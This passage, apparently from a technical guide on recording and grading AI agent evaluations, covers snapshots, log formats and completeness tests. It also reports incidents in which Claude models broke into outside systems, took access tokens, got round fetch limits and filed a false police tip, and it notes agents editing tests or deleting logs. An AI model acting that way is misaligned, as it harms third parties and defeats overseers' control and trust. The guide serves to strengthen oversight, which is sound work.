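| At the start and every 1,000 changes | 1.11 GB | 12 s |
| At the start and every 100 changes | 10.11 GB | 3 s |
| At the start and after every change, with no change log | 1,000 GB | 2 s |

Moving from the first row to the second adds 1 GB and saves 90 seconds, while moving to the third adds another 9 GB and saves only 9 more seconds. Even the second row requires 555 GB for 500 attempts. Many storage systems use less space by keeping only what has changed since the previous snapshot.

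The extra snapshots help an analyst who has to jump to one disputed moment in each of several hundred attempts, and they limit the damage from a missing log entry. An analyst who wants to test a rule against every state in order doesn't need them for speed, because a single pass through the change log covers every state in 102 seconds. For a short task with three or four changes, a snapshot at each end and a change log between them should be enough.

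If a program is writing while the harness takes a snapshot in the middle of an attempt, the copy may contain some data from before a change and some from after it. To avoid this, the harness can pause the environment while it makes the copy. It should then log the pause as waiting time, which doesn't count against the agent's time limit.

### Files, rows, screens and requests

What to copy depends on what the agent can change and how it perceives the environment.

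| Record | When an evaluator needs it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| File differences | The agent writes code or documents | Edits made and reversed between two comparisons |
| Database rows | The agent handles orders, bookings or accounts | Effects outside the database, such as emails |
| Screenshots | The agent works by looking at a screen | Anything off the screen or not yet saved |
| Network requests | The agent can reach systems that belong to others | What the other system did with the request |

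A diff lists the lines an agent added to and removed from a file. It is small and quick to read. If an agent asked to repair a program edited the test instead, the diff makes this obvious. Line-by-line comparison doesn't work for images and most spreadsheet files, so an evaluator should keep both versions of those. The diff also has to include new and deleted files.

When an agent works through a desktop, screenshots are part of the model's input, so an analyst needs the same images the model received. But the screen can differ from the stored files. For example, it may show a report with all the corrections in place, although the agent never saved them. A grader that opens the file will fail the agent, and the screenshot helps the analyst understand why. Screenshots take up far more space than text. At half a megabyte each and one per step, a 250-step attempt produces 125 MB of them.

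Recording network requests matters most when the agent can reach the open internet, because an evaluator can't take a snapshot of somebody else's server. The record should include the address, the data sent, the response and the method. The method distinguishes GET requests, which normally fetch a page, from POST requests, which usually send something, such as a completed form. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a recorder that only watches the connection can log the destination but not the contents. To log the contents, the evaluator has to route the traffic through a program that decrypts it.

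### How benchmarks check the end state

TAU-bench, the customer-service benchmark also written τ-bench, compares the whole final database with a goal state. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, define the score for an attempt as

*r* = *r*(action) × *r*(output).

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the goal and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages to the customer contain the required information. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can do only one, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent may look up anything, and it passes if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle and its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

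Because the grader compares the entire database with the goal state, it also detects unintended side effects. If the agent issued a second refund, the final state would differ from the goal state and the agent would fail. A narrower check for a $240 refund on the right booking would still pass the agent.

The method requires every task to have exactly one correct final state. If the instructions didn't specify a payment method, the simulated customer might choose a different card each time, and an agent that acted correctly would sometimes be marked as failing. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each retail task more than 40 times and examined the tasks with low or zero success rates.

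Yao and colleagues concede that a score of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success. An agent might return the bottle without asking the customer to confirm, which violates the policy but produces the same database. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) adds that a check of the final state ignores the agent's efficiency and the quality of its conversation. The benchmark can also check actions and messages, but in most tasks those checks don't count toward the main score. *A Matter of TASTE* uses the final state alone, partly to match how others report results. A published score on this benchmark is therefore good evidence that agents reach the right outcome, but much weaker evidence that they follow rules they could break without changing the database.

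According to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), the ToolSandbox benchmark, which has 1,032 scenarios and 34 tools, scores agents on whether they reach intermediate and final milestones and avoid forbidden events. For the hotel agent, checking the customer's identity could be a milestone and changing the booking's rate a forbidden event. A grader needs the tool calls or the change log to apply either rule, because a final snapshot isn't enough.

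*When Interfaces Speak* introduces UI-TAU Bench, a benchmark in which agents build a screen form for the customer to fill in and then act on the answers. It has 1,000 tasks in ten domains, and grading again requires the final database to match the expected one exactly. Checking the final state has remained popular, probably because it is easy to do and doesn't depend on a grader's opinion.

The final state also doesn't show who produced it. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that in the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to TAU-bench, both the customer and the agent can call tools. These 114 tasks resemble technical support, where the customer changes a setting on the phone while the agent works on the account. If a setting is wrong at the end, the agent may have given bad advice or the customer may have ignored good advice. The "made by" column in the change log separates the customer's changes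 from the agent's, and the messages show what the agent advised.

#### Desktop tasks

*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes how OSWorld tests agents on a full desktop operating system. Each task begins from a snapshot of a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with particular applications, files and windows open. The agent receives screenshots and responds with mouse and keyboard actions. When the attempt ends, a script inspects the machine's final state and returns a score.

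The original tasks are no longer hard for the best models, and above-human scores have been reported for several of them on a revised version called OSWorld-Verified, according to *cua-speedrun* (2026). *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that agents take over 250 steps on average on its tasks, compared with fewer than 30 in the original, and that most tasks involve at least two applications or services. The new set contains 108 workflows, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026).

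A single check at the end is less informative for longer tasks. An agent that completes 240 steps correctly and then saves the file under the wrong name may get the same zero as one that never opened the right application. OSWorld 2.0 therefore reports partial completion as well as full success. Its developers also found that agents sometimes fail because they lose track of constraints or of information they found earlier. Detecting these failures requires records from the middle of the attempt.

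Longer tasks also produce results that a script can't easily judge. A language model's evaluation makes up 11.53% of the OSWorld 2.0 score. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* describes another 2026 evaluation, by Li and colleagues, in which the judge inspects files, screenshots, logs and the agent's actions. Such a judge can consider how the agent reached the result, but only if the harness has stored all of this evidence.

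A check of the environment also covers only the part that the grader inspects. An agent could handle a refund correctly but also email the customer's card details to a stranger, and it would still pass if the comparison didn't include the email system.

### Why exact replay often fails

An analyst can rebuild a state from a change log without running anything again. The analyst may also want to replay an attempt, either by sending the recorded actions to a fresh copy of the environment or by running the agent again. Replay can help test whether a log is complete, but the second run often differs from the first.

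| What changes | Example | What to store |
|---|---|---|
| Live websites | A hotel removes a room from sale | Every response the agent received, and when |
| Random numbers | The refund tool generates a different refund number | The seed and the generated values |
| Clocks | The check-in date has passed | The environment's date and time at each tool call |
| Simulated customers | The customer gives up one message earlier | Its messages, prompt, model version and settings |
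| The agent's model | The provider has updated or withdrawn it | Its full responses and the version reported |

The environment's clock is easy to overlook. A customer who cancels on Monday for a Thursday check-in qualifies for a refund under the 48-hour rule. If a researcher repeats the attempt on Wednesday and the tools use the real date, the same booking no longer qualifies, and an agent that pays the refund seems to break the policy. Giving the environment a fixed, simulated date avoids this.

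A *seed* is the number from which a program computes a series of random numbers, and the same seed gives the same series. Reusing the seed reproduces a run only if the parts of the program draw their numbers in the same order each time. Two parts that run in parallel and share a series may swap numbers on the second run. Giving each part its own seed solves that problem, but storing the generated values is still useful as a check.

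Simulated customers vary even when evaluators try to keep them constant. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) used one fixed model as the customer in TAU-bench and set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, to zero. It still averaged five runs because the customer's behavior varied. In the original TAU-bench experiments of 2024, GPT-4o passed about 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt but only about 25% in all of eight attempts. The customer's instructions were the same each time and the tools changed the database in a fully predictable way, so the differences came from the wording the two models happened to produce. If an agent pays on one run and refuses on the next, the record of the first run may therefore still be correct.

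Stored responses avoid most of these obstacles when an analyst reviews the attempt that produced them, because the analyst can step through the web pages and customer messages that the agent received. Stored responses are less useful for testing a different agent, which may open a page that the first one never opened or ask the customer a new question. No stored response exists for these actions, so the evaluator needs a working copy of the website and a live simulated customer, and has to accept some variation between runs.

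### Keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach

An agent that can write to its own log can damage the evidence by accident. For example, it may delete the log's folder when asked to free up disk space. An agent that has broken a rule might also delete the entry on purpose. Even if no agent ever did this, an evaluator who found nothing suspicious in the log would have to consider whether the agent had edited it. Keeping the recorder outside the agent's write access rules this out and also protects the log if the environment crashes.

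The recorder should generally run on a different machine, or at least outside the agent's virtual machine, under an account that the agent's tools can't use. It should promptly send each entry to storage where no one in the environment can change it. Network traffic should pass through a recorder that the agent can't switch off or bypass.

A recorder outside a virtual machine can copy the disk but may not be able to show which program changed a file. Evaluators who need that detail can run a second recorder inside the machine. They should then treat the outer record as the reference and investigate wherever the two records differ.

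Evaluators can also use an outside record to correct their beliefs about the environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anyone who relied on the instructions would have thought the targets were simulated. A list of outgoing requests, kept outside the environment, would probably have exposed the mistake on the first day.

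### What Anthropic found in its records, and when

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) followed a month later, dated October 9. It groups the actions into four categories: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and using URL-shortening services to get around limits in a tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and considers the behavior much less severe than the four security incidents.

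In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, including a police page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. The model filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

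The model submitted the tip on July 18, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September 28. The police say Anthropic told them on October 7, while Anthropic's report gives the date as October 8. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

The police and Anthropic each had only part of the evidence. The police had the submission, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model had left the name and contact fields empty, so nothing in those fields pointed to Anthropic. Anthropic's records connected the tip to a model, a task and a set of instructions. The company also used them to establish that the web page contained no description for anyone to match. Only the police could find out what happened to the tip afterwards. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they found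 it in the website's tip records after Anthropic alerted them. It was marked as spam, and the site had never forwarded it.

The other cases show how much detail the records preserved. Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university-hosted tool it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that returned any file on request, used it to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code and used the flaw to run commands. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind the map. An evaluator who checked only the finished analysis or the resulting data would have missed both incidents.

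The delays seem to have come more from the difficulty of searching the records than from failing to keep them. According to the September assessment, Anthropic first used an AI agent to scan about 141,000 transcripts from security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The scan found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff noticed these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in them, dating from January.

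Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged the 9.2 million, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The false tip came to light 19 days after Anthropic published that result. Because the search was for serious intrusions, it provided little evidence about lesser actions such as submitting a form.

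If each run's record had included a separate field for internet access, Anthropic would not have had to infer from the text whether the run had it. A list of POST requests to outside websites could also have shortened the search for the false tip. The test was supposed to use real web pages, so visits to them were expected. POST requests were presumably far rarer, and someone could have reviewed them the next morning.

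Anthropic has since built software to block such actions and tested it on the cases in its report. According to Bot Mutiny, the software blocked all of them. This is a good use of stored records, although a test on known cases can't show how well the software will handle new ones. Anthropic has also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

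## Choosing a log format: xAPI and its alternatives

The harness's record of the timed-out refund call has about ten fields, including the booking, the amount, the start and end times and the error. Programmers could write these fields as one row of a table, as nested records, or as a sentence-like statement with a subject and a verb. The format affects which software can read the log, how large the log grows and which facts have an obvious place in it.

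Most of the formats described here use JSON or XML, two ways of writing nested data as text. A *schema* lists the fields a file may contain and the type of value each can hold, so a program can check the file.

### How xAPI works

The Experience API, or xAPI, is a format for recording what learners do. Its predecessor, SCORM, had been the dominant standard for online courses since 2000 but covered only those taken in a web browser, according to Dublin Core. xAPI also covers simulations, games and activities away from a computer. It grew out of Project TinCan, in which the ADL Initiative, a US government program, drew on a decade of experience with SCORM (ADL Initiative, *xAPI officially Becomes a Published IEEE Standard*, 2023).

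Each xAPI record is a *statement* with an actor, a verb and an object, such as "Maria answered question 4". *Log and Process Data* shows how an ordinary test log fits this pattern: the test-taker becomes the actor, the name of the event becomes the verb, and the item becomes the object. A statement can also include:

- a result, such as a score, a response, a duration, or whether the learner succeeded
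- a context, such as the course, the teacher or the attempt
- a timestamp for when the event happened
- a stored time for when the record arrived

In xAPI, a record's timestamp and its stored time can be hours apart. If a pupil answers a question at 10:00 on a tablet with no connection, and the tablet sends its records at 15:00, the timestamp is 10:00 and the stored time is 15:00. An analyst who used the stored times would conclude that the pupil had answered all the questions within a few seconds.

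Programs send their statements to a *learning record store*, which IEEE (2023) defines as a system that lets other software track and retrieve them over the web. No program can overwrite a statement once the store has accepted it. To withdraw a mistake, a program sends a second statement that voids the first. The original stays in the store, so an analyst can see what changed. Programs can also sign statements digitally, but Rustici Software, a company that makes xAPI products, says the receiving system usually trusts the sender instead.

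Anybody can define a new xAPI verb, so one game might log "finished" and another "completed" for the same act. A *profile* reduces this variation. It is a published document that fixes the verbs, object types and extra fields for one kind of activity. It can also specify which fields a statement must have and in what order statements should occur. The Serious Games profile, for example, covers levels, missions, progress and the completion of challenges. *Open Game Data* (Gagnon, Swanson and Harpstead) reports that the program T-Mon uses this profile to calculate progress and time automatically. Developers who follow the profile therefore don't have to write their own code for these measures.

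The current version is xAPI 2.0. The IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, approved it in March 2023 as IEEE 9274.1.1-2023 and published it that October. The same text became an international standard in 2025, ISO/IEC/IEEE 39274-1-1:2025, according to IEEE's cover text. Little changed for existing users. Rustici Software's *What vendors can do to prepare for xAPI 2.0* told companies that they generally didn't need to do anything right away.

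### The refund call as an xAPI statement

The table shows how a programmer might write the call for booking H-4471 in xAPI, if attempt 12 began at exactly 14:00.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Actor | The account "main-agent" on the hotel's test system |
| Verb | "requested" |
| Object | Refund on booking H-4471 |
| Result | Response: "No response. The refund may have gone through." Duration: 30 seconds |
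| Context | Attempt 12 |
| Extensions | Event 31; model call 9; versions of the model, scaffold and tool; full arguments, including the amount of $240 |
| Timestamp | 14:03:32.4 |
| Stored | 14:04:02.6 |

The statement makes sense as a sentence, and xAPI has standard fields for the response and duration. But the most important fact, the amount, is in the extensions, which each designer fills in freely. A general reporting tool could count refund requests, but it would have no standard way to find the amounts or identify the eligible bookings.

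The xAPI actor is also awkward for AI agents, because the account "main-agent" might run on one model this week and another next week, whereas a pupil remains the same person throughout a test. A report that groups results by actor will then mix the two models. Giving each model its own account fixes this, but the report will still mix different scaffolds.

A statement can record success as true or false, but neither is right for a timeout. "False" would suggest that no refund went through, and nobody can tell that from a timeout, so the programmer should leave the success field out.

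Version 1.0.3 of the specification also allows the timestamp of an event that takes time to mark its start, its end or any point between. If one program marks the start and another the end, the same 30-second refund call will appear 30 seconds later in the second log, possibly after an event that it preceded. A profile can specify which point everyone who follows it should use.

xAPI statements are long because each one repeats the details of the actor and the verb. The designers of the Serious Games profile acknowledged that this could strain the connection in fast-moving games. If a statement takes 1,000 bytes and a row in a table takes 150, a game with 3,000 events per pupil produces 3 MB for each pupil in xAPI and 0.45 MB in a table. Compression reduces the difference. xAPI is probably best for events that a teacher would recognize, such as finishing a level, and less suitable for logging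 every click or tool call.

### Formats built for other purposes

Caliper comes from 1EdTech, an association of education suppliers and institutions. Its events also have an actor, an action and an object, but the actions come from a fixed list. For assessments, the list includes starting, pausing, resuming and submitting. The fixed list makes records from different course systems easier to compare than xAPI statements with custom verbs. But it has no action for cutting a rope or requesting a refund, so a designer would have to use a vague action and put the details elsewhere.

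XES, an IEEE standard first published in 2016, was designed for process mining, the study of how cases such as insurance claims move through an organization. An XES log is a set of cases, each with a sequence of events. A test attempt fits this structure well, and process-mining software could show how many agents checked the customer's identity before paying. *Log and Process Data* describes XES as the most attractive format for making logs readable by different tools, but warns that researchers who don't know the standard can't read or check the files without extra software.

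Researchers who use statistics packages may prefer ordinary tables. Suppose a log has ten types of event, five fields that every event shares, and four more for each type. A single table for all the events needs 45 columns, but each row fills only nine of them, so 80% of the cells are empty. A separate table for each type needs only nine columns and has no empty cells. *Log and Process Data* recommends this arrangement because it also lets designers define each column clearly. However, an analyst has to combine the tables and sort the rows to see the sequence of events. LogFSM, a package for the statistics language R, can produce both XES and tables from the same data, so designers don't always have to choose between them.

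#### Open Game Data

Open Game Data, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, is a set of conventions and shared software for research on learning games. Gagnon and Swanson explain in *Open Game Data* that they borrowed the idea of a common structure from xAPI but found its records too long for games that log events at a high rate. Twenty games with millions of players a year used the system in 2024.

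Every event has the same basic fields, such as the game, session, time and position in the sequence of events. Two more fields, with game-specific contents, hold the state of the game when the event occurred and the details of the event. When a player completes a puzzle, for example, the state field contains the old score and the details field contains the new one. This format would suit the rule about air resistance in Physics Playground, which needs a slider's old and new values.

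Each event also has separate version numbers for the game and for its logging code. Programmers must increase the logging code's version number whenever they change the structure of an event's details. This would flag changes like the recoding of events in Save Patch.

Another field shows whether the game logged an event directly or an analysis program added it later. Gagnon and Swanson give the example of deciding when a player is idle, which depends on an arbitrary time limit. If the game logged "idle" after 60 seconds, analysts could not later apply a 30-second limit. A program that adds the event afterwards can use either limit.

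#### A schema from educational testing

*Taming Log Files From Game/Simulation-Based Assessments* (Hao, Smith and colleagues, 2016) proposes a general XML schema for logs from games and simulations used as tests. It also introduces glassPy, a Python package for extracting information from these logs, and demonstrates both on SimCityEDU, a game-based assessment. The schema is the only one of these formats designed specifically for assessment, but a demonstration on one game can't establish how well it suits others.

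| Format | Built for | Best suited to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAPI | Learning records from many systems | Products from different suppliers that report to one store | Long records, and verbs that vary without a profile |
| Caliper | Reports from course software | Activities on its list of actions | Few suitable actions for simulations |
| XES | Process mining | Questions about the order of steps | Hard to read without special software |
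| One table per event type | Statistical analysis and archiving | Researchers who use statistics packages | Analysts have to combine tables to see the sequence |
| Open Game Data | Research on learning games | Frequent events and changing games | Each game defines its own details |
| Schema by Hao and colleagues | Tests based on games and simulations | Teams that want to use glassPy | Demonstrated on one game |

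### The evidence trace file

Programmers keep logs to monitor software and find faults. Hao and Mislevy (2018), in *The Evidence Trace File*, argue that assessment logs have a fundamentally different purpose, to capture evidence of what a test-taker can do. They write that putting both kinds of information in one log can cause confusion and even confrontation between designers, developers and scoring experts, and they propose a separate *evidence trace file* for the assessment data.

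For the refund agent, the two files might divide the information like this:

| Information | System log | Evidence trace file |
|---|---|---|
| Refund request, with booking and amount | Yes | Yes |
| Text that the model received after the timeout | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the booking was eligible at that moment | Perhaps not | Yes |
| Memory used by the payment server | Yes | No |
| A programmer's debugging messages | Yes | No |

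Designers and scoring experts specify what the file must contain, and developers can organize their own logs however they like as long as they deliver this file. A written specification could have given PIAAC's developers a reason to check the pauses after typed numbers before the test was given. Hao and Mislevy also suggest using such files for ordinary multiple-choice tests, where they could record timings, changed answers and the use of on-screen tools.

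But an evidence trace file contains only what its planners foresaw, so it makes sense to keep the system log too, and to give each entry in the trace file an identifier that links it to the original event.

### Formats for agent runs

#### Inspect logs

Inspect produces one log for each task in an evaluation, containing the settings, every attempt, the scores and any errors. According to UK AISI, the default format, ".eval", is about an eighth the size of plain JSON, and users can convert between the two. The log structure is currently at version 2, and Inspect can print the log schema for programmers who want to read the logs with other software.

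If someone corrects a score, Inspect keeps the original value, the editor's name, and the reason for the change. If a grader turns out to be faulty, an analyst can then compare the results before and after the correction.

Inspect stores large pieces of text and images once, as attachments, and puts references where they appeared. If a program reads the file directly and doesn't restore the attachments, a search for "48 hours" could miss the refund policy even though the log contains it. Inspect also offers quick summaries, but they leave out images in the input and shorten long text in the metadata, so they aren't enough on their own for converting a log.

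#### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

OpenTelemetry's *semantic conventions* are standard names for the facts attached to each operation's span, such as the model or the number of output tokens. OpenTelemetry is designed for monitoring software in use, and its defaults suit that purpose.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires only the operation name and the provider name in every record of a call to an agent. If the call ended in an error, the record must also include the type of error, such as a timeout. Token counts and the reason the model stopped are recommended. Messages are optional, and programs record them only if someone turns this on. A record can therefore follow the conventions without containing anything the customer or the agent wrote. This default is sensible for a company that handles private conversations, but an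 evaluator has to turn on message recording before the first attempt.

The conventions are also still changing. In June 2026, Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported that version 1.42.0 had moved them to their own repository. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reported that the repository had no official release as of August 21. Under the transition rules, older software should keep its existing names until a user opts into the new ones. Two fully updated programs may therefore use different names for the same fact.

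Several rival sets of names add to the problem. Zach Groves, an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, describes OpenLLMetry as a mixture of newer conventions, older ones and its own names. OpenInference is presented as compatible with OpenTelemetry but doesn't use its names for generative AI. Groves also found teams that believed they were sending data in version 1.37 when the data was in an older or nonstandard format. Such mistakes go unnoticed because dashboards show zeros, not an error, when the names don't match, according to slides from the 2026 Observability Summit. An evaluator comparing costs on such a dashboard might conclude that one agent had used no tokens.

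#### Formats for exchanging trajectories

The Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF) shows the clearest signs of being used to move trajectories between tools. It comes from Harbor, a framework for evaluating and improving agents. Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* describes a JSON file that names the agent, its version and its model, and lists numbered steps. Each step comes from the user, the agent or the system, and can include a message, written reasoning, tool calls, their results and token counts. Harbor can produce these files for six agents, including Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands.

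Other organizations have adopted ATIF. Transluce's *Harbor* explains how to import ATIF files into Docent, a tool for analyzing agents' logs. Docent can also read Inspect's files, according to Transluce's *Inspect*. The developers of the Go programming language have written software to read ATIF. The format has developed quickly. Harbor's page covers version 1.4, while PyPI's *atif*, an independent Python package, implements version 1.8. Each file includes its version number, which a program should check before reading the rest.

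In version 1.4, a tool call and its result share one step with a single timestamp, so the standard fields can't show that the refund tool took 30 seconds to time out. NVIDIA's *nat.atif* puts timing and the links between nested calls into a free-form field called "extra". Other programs can open the file but may not be able to interpret those entries. The grade may also be missing from the trajectory file, because Harbor keeps results in a separate file next to it. Anyone who shares a trajectory as evidence for a score should share the whole folder.

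NVIDIA's *Agent Trajectory Observability Format (ATOF) Core Specification* defines a more detailed format for events, which a program can use to build an ATIF file. It requires separate start and end events for each operation, so the 30 seconds would be visible. But version 0.1 has no standard field for whether an operation succeeded, failed or was cancelled, so an analyst has to infer this from data that each producer arranges in its own way. NVIDIA lists such a field as a possible addition.

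| Format | Built for | Version in 2026 | What an evaluator should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect log | Running and reviewing evaluations | 2 | Does the software that reads the file restore attachments? |
| OpenTelemetry conventions | Monitoring software in use | In development | Has someone turned on the recording of messages? |
| ATIF | Exchanging trajectories, debugging and training | 1.8 | Where are the tool times and the grade? |
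| ATOF | Capturing an agent's events as they happen | 0.1 | How does the producer record failures? |

### Shared syntax, different meanings

Two programmers can mean different things by the same field, even when a schema guarantees that the field exists and contains text. Suppose a reading app logs "completed" when a pupil reaches the last page, while a testing platform logs it when the pupil presses "Submit". If 90 of 100 pupils reach the last page and 70 press "Submit", their completion rate is 90% in the first system and 70% in the second. Both systems could produce valid xAPI statements with the same official identifier for "completed".

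In an xAPI result, "success" means that the learner succeeded, but in the status field of an Inspect log it means that the evaluation ran without an error. Suppose Inspect runs 100 attempts without an error and the agent passes 62. A programmer who copied Inspect's status into xAPI's success field would turn a 62% pass rate into 100%, and no schema check would detect the mistake.

Numeric fields can cause the same problem. OpenHands records running totals of tokens, but ATIF uses a separate count for each step, so Harbor's converter subtracts each total from the next. If the totals after three steps are 500, 1,200 and 2,000, the correct counts are 500, 700 and 800. If a converter copied the totals instead, the file would still have the right structure, but an analyst who added up the steps would get 3,700 tokens instead of 2,000.

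The meaning of a field can also change within one project. Event numbers in a session start at 1 in the 2023 account of Open Game Data, but at 0 in the 2024 account. Under the 2024 rules, a program that inserts a calculated event must also renumber all the events after it. "Event 13" can therefore refer to three different moments, depending on the year and on whether a program has already inserted events earlier in the log. Analysts who cite individual events as evidence should keep the original numbers in a separate field.

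The remedy is a *data dictionary*, a document that defines each field. For "completed", it should specify what triggers the event, which program writes it, and what it means if the event is missing. For a number, it should give the unit and whether the value is a total or a difference. Definitions can still be ambiguous, so it helps to run the same few attempts through both systems and compare the logs. Groves reports that ambiguities in the OpenTelemetry conventions became clear only when developers implemented the conventions at both the sending and receiving ends.

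### How to choose a format

The worksheet of claims, evidence rules and fields provides most of the criteria:

- Does every field that an evidence rule needs have a defined place, or would it end up among the extensions?
- Can the format preserve the order of events, their start and end times, and the links between parallel branches?
- Can it distinguish a missing value from zero, and an unknown result from a failure?
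- Will the people who analyze the log have software that can read it?
- Can the system handle the volume if every event uses this format?
- Does each file include the version of the format, and is there a published schema to check it against?

The answers will often lead to more than one format. A publisher whose games send data to many school systems might use Open Game Data for its own research and send the schools a few important events in xAPI. An evaluator of AI agents will usually do best to keep the harness's own log and export ATIF files for colleagues who use other tools. A company that already monitors its software with OpenTelemetry can use it for the refund agent too, as long as it records the messages during tests and restricts who can read them.

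#### Testing a conversion for lost fields

Harbor can load a trajectory from one agent into another by converting the ATIF file into the second agent's own format. Its *Loading trajectories* page warns that this conversion may leave out system messages, non-text content and details specific to one agent. If the refund policy was in a system message, the second agent could continue the conversation without it. Loading a session in its original format loses nothing but works only with the same agent. Neither method restores the files in the agent's environment, so the evaluator still needs a snapshot.

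Designers can find such losses with a small test before they rely on a converter:

1. Create a few attempts that contain every type of event, along with awkward cases: a failed call, a missing value, a real zero, an image, a very long text, two parallel calls and a corrected score.
2. List every field in the original log and count how many values it has.
3. Convert the log and count again, looking in the new file for fields that have moved.
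4. Compare the values themselves, because a time rounded to the nearest second still counts as one value.
5. Apply the evidence rules to both versions and compare the results.

In this invented example, the test log has ten attempts with 40 tool calls, of which 12 are refund requests.

| Field | Values before | Values after | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's instructions | 10 | 0 | Lost |
| Tool arguments | 40 | 40 | Kept |
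| Tool start times | 40 | 0 | Lost |
| Images | 6 | 0 | Lost |
| Refund amounts | 12 | 40 | 28 empty fields became zeros |

The last row shows why designers should investigate increases as well as losses. The 28 zeros would make an average refund calculated from the converted log 70% lower. Applying the evidence rules can expose less obvious damage. If the agent checked the customer's identity at 12.1 seconds and paid at 12.4, rounding puts both events at 12 seconds, and a rule that compares their times can no longer determine which came first.

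Another common check is to convert the log to the new format and back, then compare the result with the original. This detects many losses, but a faulty converter can still pass. It might store the whole original log in a single "extra" field that no other program would read, then restore everything from that field. Or it might treat seconds as milliseconds in both directions, so that the two errors cancel out. Someone should therefore also open the converted file with the software that its recipients will use.

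#### Whether to agree on one format now

Kirgis and colleagues call interoperability between log formats crucial for reliable and reproducible log analysis. They also see short-term value in the current variety, because it helps the field avoid "premature convergence on inferior approaches".

The development of ATIF supports both points. Its adoption by several organizations shows that people want to exchange trajectories. But versions 1.3 and 1.4 added fields for numerical token IDs, which are useful mainly for training models, while tool start times still had no standard field. Evaluators who had also kept their original logs could add those times once a later version or another format supported them, but anyone who had kept only version 1.4 files would have lost them permanently.

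Evaluators can agree on definitions before any one format becomes standard. They could decide now what counts as a completed attempt, when a tool call begins, and how to mark an attempt that no grader has judged. These definitions would remain useful even if all the current formats fell out of use.

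## Testing whether the log is complete

A log can pass every schema check and still lack an event that an evidence rule needs. Designers can find these gaps by trying to rebuild something from the log, such as a pupil's answers, and comparing the result with an independent record. Kroehne and Goldhammer set out four conditions for this in 2018, and *Log and Process Data* explains them with examples.

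### The four completeness conditions

A log has *response completeness* if an analyst can reconstruct every final answer from it. Suppose a pupil selects option A and then changes to C. If the log contains both selections in order, the analyst can work out that the final answer was C, even without timestamps.

*Progress completeness* means that an analyst can rebuild the answers as they stood at any moment. For this, the software has to log each change immediately and with an accurate time. PIAAC's logs don't meet this condition for typed numbers, because those reached the server late.

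*Replay completeness* means that an analyst could use the log to recreate a video of everything the screen displayed. The log must therefore record scrolling, warning messages, timers and the window size as well as the answers. The developers of CBA ItemBuilder have aimed for this since version 9.8, but their replays still don't show the mouse pointer.

*State completeness* means that the log contains the events needed to identify every transition between the process states that the analyst has chosen.

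Replay completeness implies progress completeness as long as the screen displays every answer, and progress completeness implies response completeness. Neither implication works in reverse.

State completeness doesn't fit into this chain because it depends on which states the analyst chooses. To divide a pupil's work into "before the first answer" and "after the first answer", an analyst needs only one event. If the analyst adds "reading the help page", the log also needs events for opening and closing that page. The same log can therefore be complete for one study but not for another. A log that stores the time of each answer but not the selected option could be complete for the two original states, although nobody could reconstruct the answers from it.

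The conditions carry over to AI agents with some changes.

| Condition | What an analyst can rebuild for a pupil | What an analyst can rebuild for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Response | The final answers | The final refunds and messages to the customer |
| Progress | The answers at any moment | The database and the conversation at any moment |
| Replay | Everything on the screen | The exact input to every model call |
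| State | The start and end of each chosen state, such as reading a page | The start and end of each chosen state, such as waiting for the payment service |

For an agent, replay completeness no longer implies progress completeness, so each needs its own test. In the earlier double-refund example, an evaluator could rebuild every model input perfectly and still not know about the first payment.

Few assessments need all four. If an evidence rule depends only on the order of two events, an exact copy of every model input mainly helps rule out other explanations.

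### Turning the conditions into tests

#### Recomputing the scores

To test response completeness, an analyst recomputes the scores from the log and compares them with the stored ones. For the refund agent, the analyst applies the logged tool calls to a fresh copy of the database and grades the result. Any disagreement points to a fault in the log, the stored score or the recomputation.

Liu replayed the actions stored in HAL's records from TAU-bench Airline. Among the tasks that required at least two actions, the replay reproduced the stored score in only 70% of the records. Agreement rose to 92% after Liu removed the grader's actions, which HAL had stored as the agent's.

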